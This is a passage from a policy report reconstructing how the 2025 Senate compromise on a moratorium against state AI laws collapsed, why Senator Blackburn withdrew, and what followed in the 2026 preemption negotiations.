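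Their claim was closer to the truth about federal money, because a participating state had to certify its own compliance. Before bringing a case under a law that might not be exempt, an attorney general would have had to weigh that single case against the risk of losing the state's entire broadband grant, and might have dropped it even with a good argument that the exemption applied.

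## How the agreement collapsed and why

Blackburn and Cruz announced the compromise on the evening of Sunday 29 June. On Monday morning it looked likely to pass, because Republicans seemed to have the votes even without Hawley and Paul, Nguyen wrote in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, a report for The Verge. By Monday night Blackburn had withdrawn from the agreement.

### Monday 30 June

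Opponents had started responding to the text overnight. Arnold and Bullock's analysis for the Institute for Law & AI appeared late on Sunday, and advocacy groups passed it on to Senate leaders on Monday, according to *Who really won the moratorium fight?* in Transformer, an AI policy newsletter. The coalition of over 130 organisations sent its letter the same day. The Consumer Federation of America complained in *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous for Consumers* (2025) that the senators had made it easier for technology companies to escape accountability. Cantwell called the deal "Section 230 on steroids", after the provision that shields online platforms from some liability for what their users post (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*). She and Markey filed their amendment to delete the moratorium.

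A separate campaign began on the right. At about 8 a.m., Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who heads the Article III Project, called Steve Bannon and asked for the first hour of his podcast. Bannon disliked the moratorium but, according to Nguyen, had thought the matter was settled, because a compromise that satisfied Blackburn was presumably good enough for Trump's populist supporters. Davis told him that the new version was "actually worse than the original". After the segment, Bannon spoke to Blackburn by phone. He says he told her that his audience would support her with calls and messages and that she did not have to compromise.

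At 2 p.m. a technology lobbyist texted Nguyen that Blackburn would apparently offer an amendment to delete the provision. At about 6 p.m., while a Republican aide was still telling reporters that Blackburn supported the deal, Bannon told his audience that she had withdrawn from it. He later said that she had told him shortly before.

Blackburn released her statement at about 8 p.m. She thanked Cruz for his efforts but said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She said the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed KOSA and an online privacy framework. When Axios asked whether she was negotiating further changes, her spokesperson said she now supported removing the provision.

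About an hour later, Blackburn filed the strike amendment with Cantwell as co-sponsor. It was the same amendment Cantwell had introduced with Markey, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The legal news service MLex carried the story at 10.28 p.m. Washington time (Whitford, 2025, *US Senator Blackburn opposes latest proposal to pause state AI laws*).

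Susan Collins of Maine, a moderate Republican, then signed on too. With Blackburn, Hawley and Paul, she gave the Democrats the four Republicans they needed, even if Johnson changed his mind. Cruz did not concede, telling a reporter at around 10 p.m. that "the night is young."

Cruz's best remaining hope was a public endorsement from President Trump, which might have brought Republicans back. Nguyen reported a rumour that Trump would issue a statement at 1 a.m., but he never did.

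### On the Senate floor

Some time after 4 a.m. on Tuesday 1 July, Thune obtained the Senate's consent to take up six amendments in a fixed order. The Congressional Record shows amendment 2602, the compromise, first on his list and the strike amendment second. On that schedule, Cruz would have needed a majority to adopt the compromise and then enough votes to stop the Senate from deleting the section that contained it. A tie would have been enough for him on the second vote, but on the first only if the vice-president voted for the compromise.

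Cruz called up amendment 2602 and then gave up on it. He said that in the Senate "your word is your currency", and that "the other side" had backed out "a couple of hours ago". By Nguyen's timetable, Blackburn had made her statement eight hours earlier. Cruz may have been speaking loosely after a long night, or the two offices may have kept talking after she withdrew. Her spokesperson's reply to Axios makes continued talks less likely.

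Cruz blamed "outside interests" for the collapse and said many of his colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter. He therefore withdrew the compromise and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted.

Blackburn agreed that there had been "problems with the language" and regretted that she and Cruz had not found a compromise that would protect the governors, state legislators, attorneys general and House members who had expressed concern about it. She repeated her argument of 18 June that the states were filling a gap left by Congress, which had failed to pass online privacy legislation, the NO FAKES Act or the COPIED Act, another AI bill.

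Cruz suggested a voice vote, but Blackburn asked for a roll call, and the Senate adopted her amendment to delete the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) puts the vote at around 4.30 a.m. Cruz voted for the amendment, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it.

### What the 99–1 vote measured

The Senate never voted on the compromise. After Cruz withdrew it, senators could vote only on whether to delete section 40012, which still contained the ten-year pause. Those who opposed a ten-year pause but would have accepted a five-year one with exemptions could not vote for that version.

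The result was also settled before the roll call. Four Republicans had committed to deleting the provision, and its own sponsor had just recommended doing so. Any senator who voted to keep the moratorium would have gone on record against 17 Republican governors and gained nothing.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who had supported the moratorium, gave a similar explanation in a post reproduced in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a commentary on the defeat. He said that Republican leaders used the vote to reunite their members before the final vote on the bill, after Blackburn's withdrawal had thrown them "into chaos". He said they wanted a 100–0 result partly because such a lopsided vote would signal that it was not the real count. He called the outcome "a really close win" for the moratorium's opponents.

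Chilson had a reason to make the defeat look narrow, but the Congressional Record supports much of what he wrote. Cruz's offer of a voice vote was plainly an attempt to spare his colleagues a recorded vote. The offer fits less well with a plan for a unanimous roll call, since the Senate held a roll call only because Blackburn asked for one. Republican leaders may have told their members to vote together after she asked.

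Tillis's vote is also a poor measure of support. Brown and O'Brien (2025) noted in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that he opposed Trump's whole budget bill. The commentary that reproduced Chilson's post attributed Tillis's vote to a policy of opposing every amendment. Chilson said that Tillis had hardly been involved in the dispute.

It is uncertain whether the compromise would have survived if Blackburn had kept supporting it. Opponents would have needed one more Republican besides Hawley, Paul and Johnson. Collins might have been the fourth, but she joined the amendment to strike the moratorium only after Blackburn had changed sides, and might not have done so otherwise.

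### Why Blackburn withdrew

The wording of amendment 2602, which Blackburn had negotiated herself and put her name on, did not change between Sunday and Monday. Either she learned something new about the text, or supporting it became politically harder, or both.

IAPP published the most specific account of the first kind. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, who runs its Washington office, wrote that the coalition's letter "appears" to have sparked Blackburn's reversal because it pointed out that the burden condition could still defeat state laws on children's safety. According to Zweifel-Keegan, she asked Cruz to remove the condition, and "when Cruz wouldn't remove the language, Blackburn walked." The letter and its date are documented, but its effect on Blackburn is an inference, and Zweifel-Keegan named no source for Cruz's refusal. Neither senator mentioned a refusal on the floor.

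Blackburn's words fit this account well. She criticized the language in both her statement and her speech, and the people she said it failed were those the exemption was supposed to protect. Transformer likewise concluded that she was willing to deal while she thought child-safety and likeness laws were safe, and that she backed out "only when it became clear that she was wrong". That is too strong, since lawyers could reasonably disagree about what the condition covered. But she had presented the deal as protection for children and musicians, and serious doubt about whether it protected them would have been enough to make it a bad deal for her.

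Republican staff and conservative technology lobbyists, however, told Nguyen that Davis and Bannon were entirely responsible for the Senate's reversal. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, said that events had "basically" gone the way they described. Davis claimed that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times in a day.

Some of this account is well supported. The broadcasts were public, and Bannon announced Blackburn's decision two hours before she did, so he had very probably spoken to her. That does not show that he changed her mind. After Nguyen's article appeared, Blackburn's spokesperson, Audrey Cook, disputed that he had persuaded her to leave the deal. Both sides had reasons to favor their own version. Bannon and Davis were claiming a victory, and a senator's office would be reluctant to admit that a podcast host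 had made her decision for her.

Davis may have had more influence on what happened after Blackburn withdrew. He told the Associated Press that he had texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral, against pressure from Cruz, Commerce Secretary Lutnick and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI (Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban on State* (2025)). Cruz said Trump had praised the agreement privately on Sunday night, but Trump did not praise it publicly on Monday, when doing so might have helped. Only Davis's account links his texts to Trump's silence, and Trump had another reason to stay out of the dispute, since he wanted the whole bill passed by 4 July and his party was divided over this part of it.

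The legal criticism and the populist campaign probably reinforced each other. Davis complained that the compromise was worse than the original, and so did the AFL-CIO and the Consumer Federation of America, whose politics are very different from his. Doubts about the exemption gave Blackburn a reason to withdraw that she could state publicly, and Bannon offered her the support of conservative voters if she did. No source shows which of these came first in her thinking. The lobbyist's text shows only that word of her change of mind was spreading by 2 p.m.

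The condition in her statement, that Congress should pass federal protections first, does not explain the reversal, because Congress had passed neither KOSA nor a privacy law when she made the deal on Sunday. Transformer, citing Politico, reported that she had agreed to it partly because she thought Cruz would then be more likely to advance KOSA through his committee. If so, she knew that withdrawing could mean losing his help with the bill. IAPP found leaders of both chambers' commerce committees frustrated with her, and judged that KOSA and the NO FAKES Act had become much less likely to move forward.

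Blackburn also mentioned the governors and attorneys general, and Skrmetti praised her in the statement her office issued after the vote. Their opposition made the deal harder to defend at home, but it doesn't explain why she dropped the deal on Monday, because both groups had objected publicly before she reached it.

Cruz's explanation was the least convincing. The "outside interests" he listed were the Chinese government, Governor Gavin Newsom of California, Mayor Karen Bass of Los Angeles, the New York politician Zohran Mamdani, the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten, and "transgender groups and radical leftwing groups". Outside groups did lobby against the compromise, but nothing suggests that anyone he named had influence over a conservative senator from Tennessee. As Brown and O'Brien pointed out, he left out the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who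 had opposed him. He also left out Davis and Bannon.

Thierer, who had first proposed the moratorium, told the Associated Press that hostility among Republicans to large technology companies had been "the differentiating factor".

### Preemption in exchange for federal laws

Blackburn restated her condition in an article on 7 July 2025 and added the NO FAKES Act to the laws that Congress should pass first. By November, Republicans were promoting preemption again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). PYMNTS, citing the Washington Post, reported one plan to put preemption in an online safety package that included NO FAKES to attract her support. In March 2026 she published her own preemption draft, based on KOSA and NO FAKES (Duball, *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*).

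In June the White House offered KOSA, NO FAKES and age verification in return for a three-year block on state AI regulation (Stan's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (2026)). Blackburn led the work on the text, which her spokesperson said was not "blanket pre-emption" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The reported terms included no general privacy law, and Congress would have passed the protections together with preemption instead of before it. She had therefore relaxed her condition considerably. A rival House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan also proposed three years of preemption (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

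Cruz was again an obstacle. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), drawing on Politico, reported that he told Trump over the summer that the package had no realistic path through the Senate. On 30 September Blackburn tried to pass NO FAKES by unanimous consent, and Cruz objected on free-speech grounds. By then, Senate negotiators had drafted another bill that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

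The states' differing laws were still in place in December 2026. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected them to outlast the Democrats' midterm victory but thought the new Congress could produce a federal standard.
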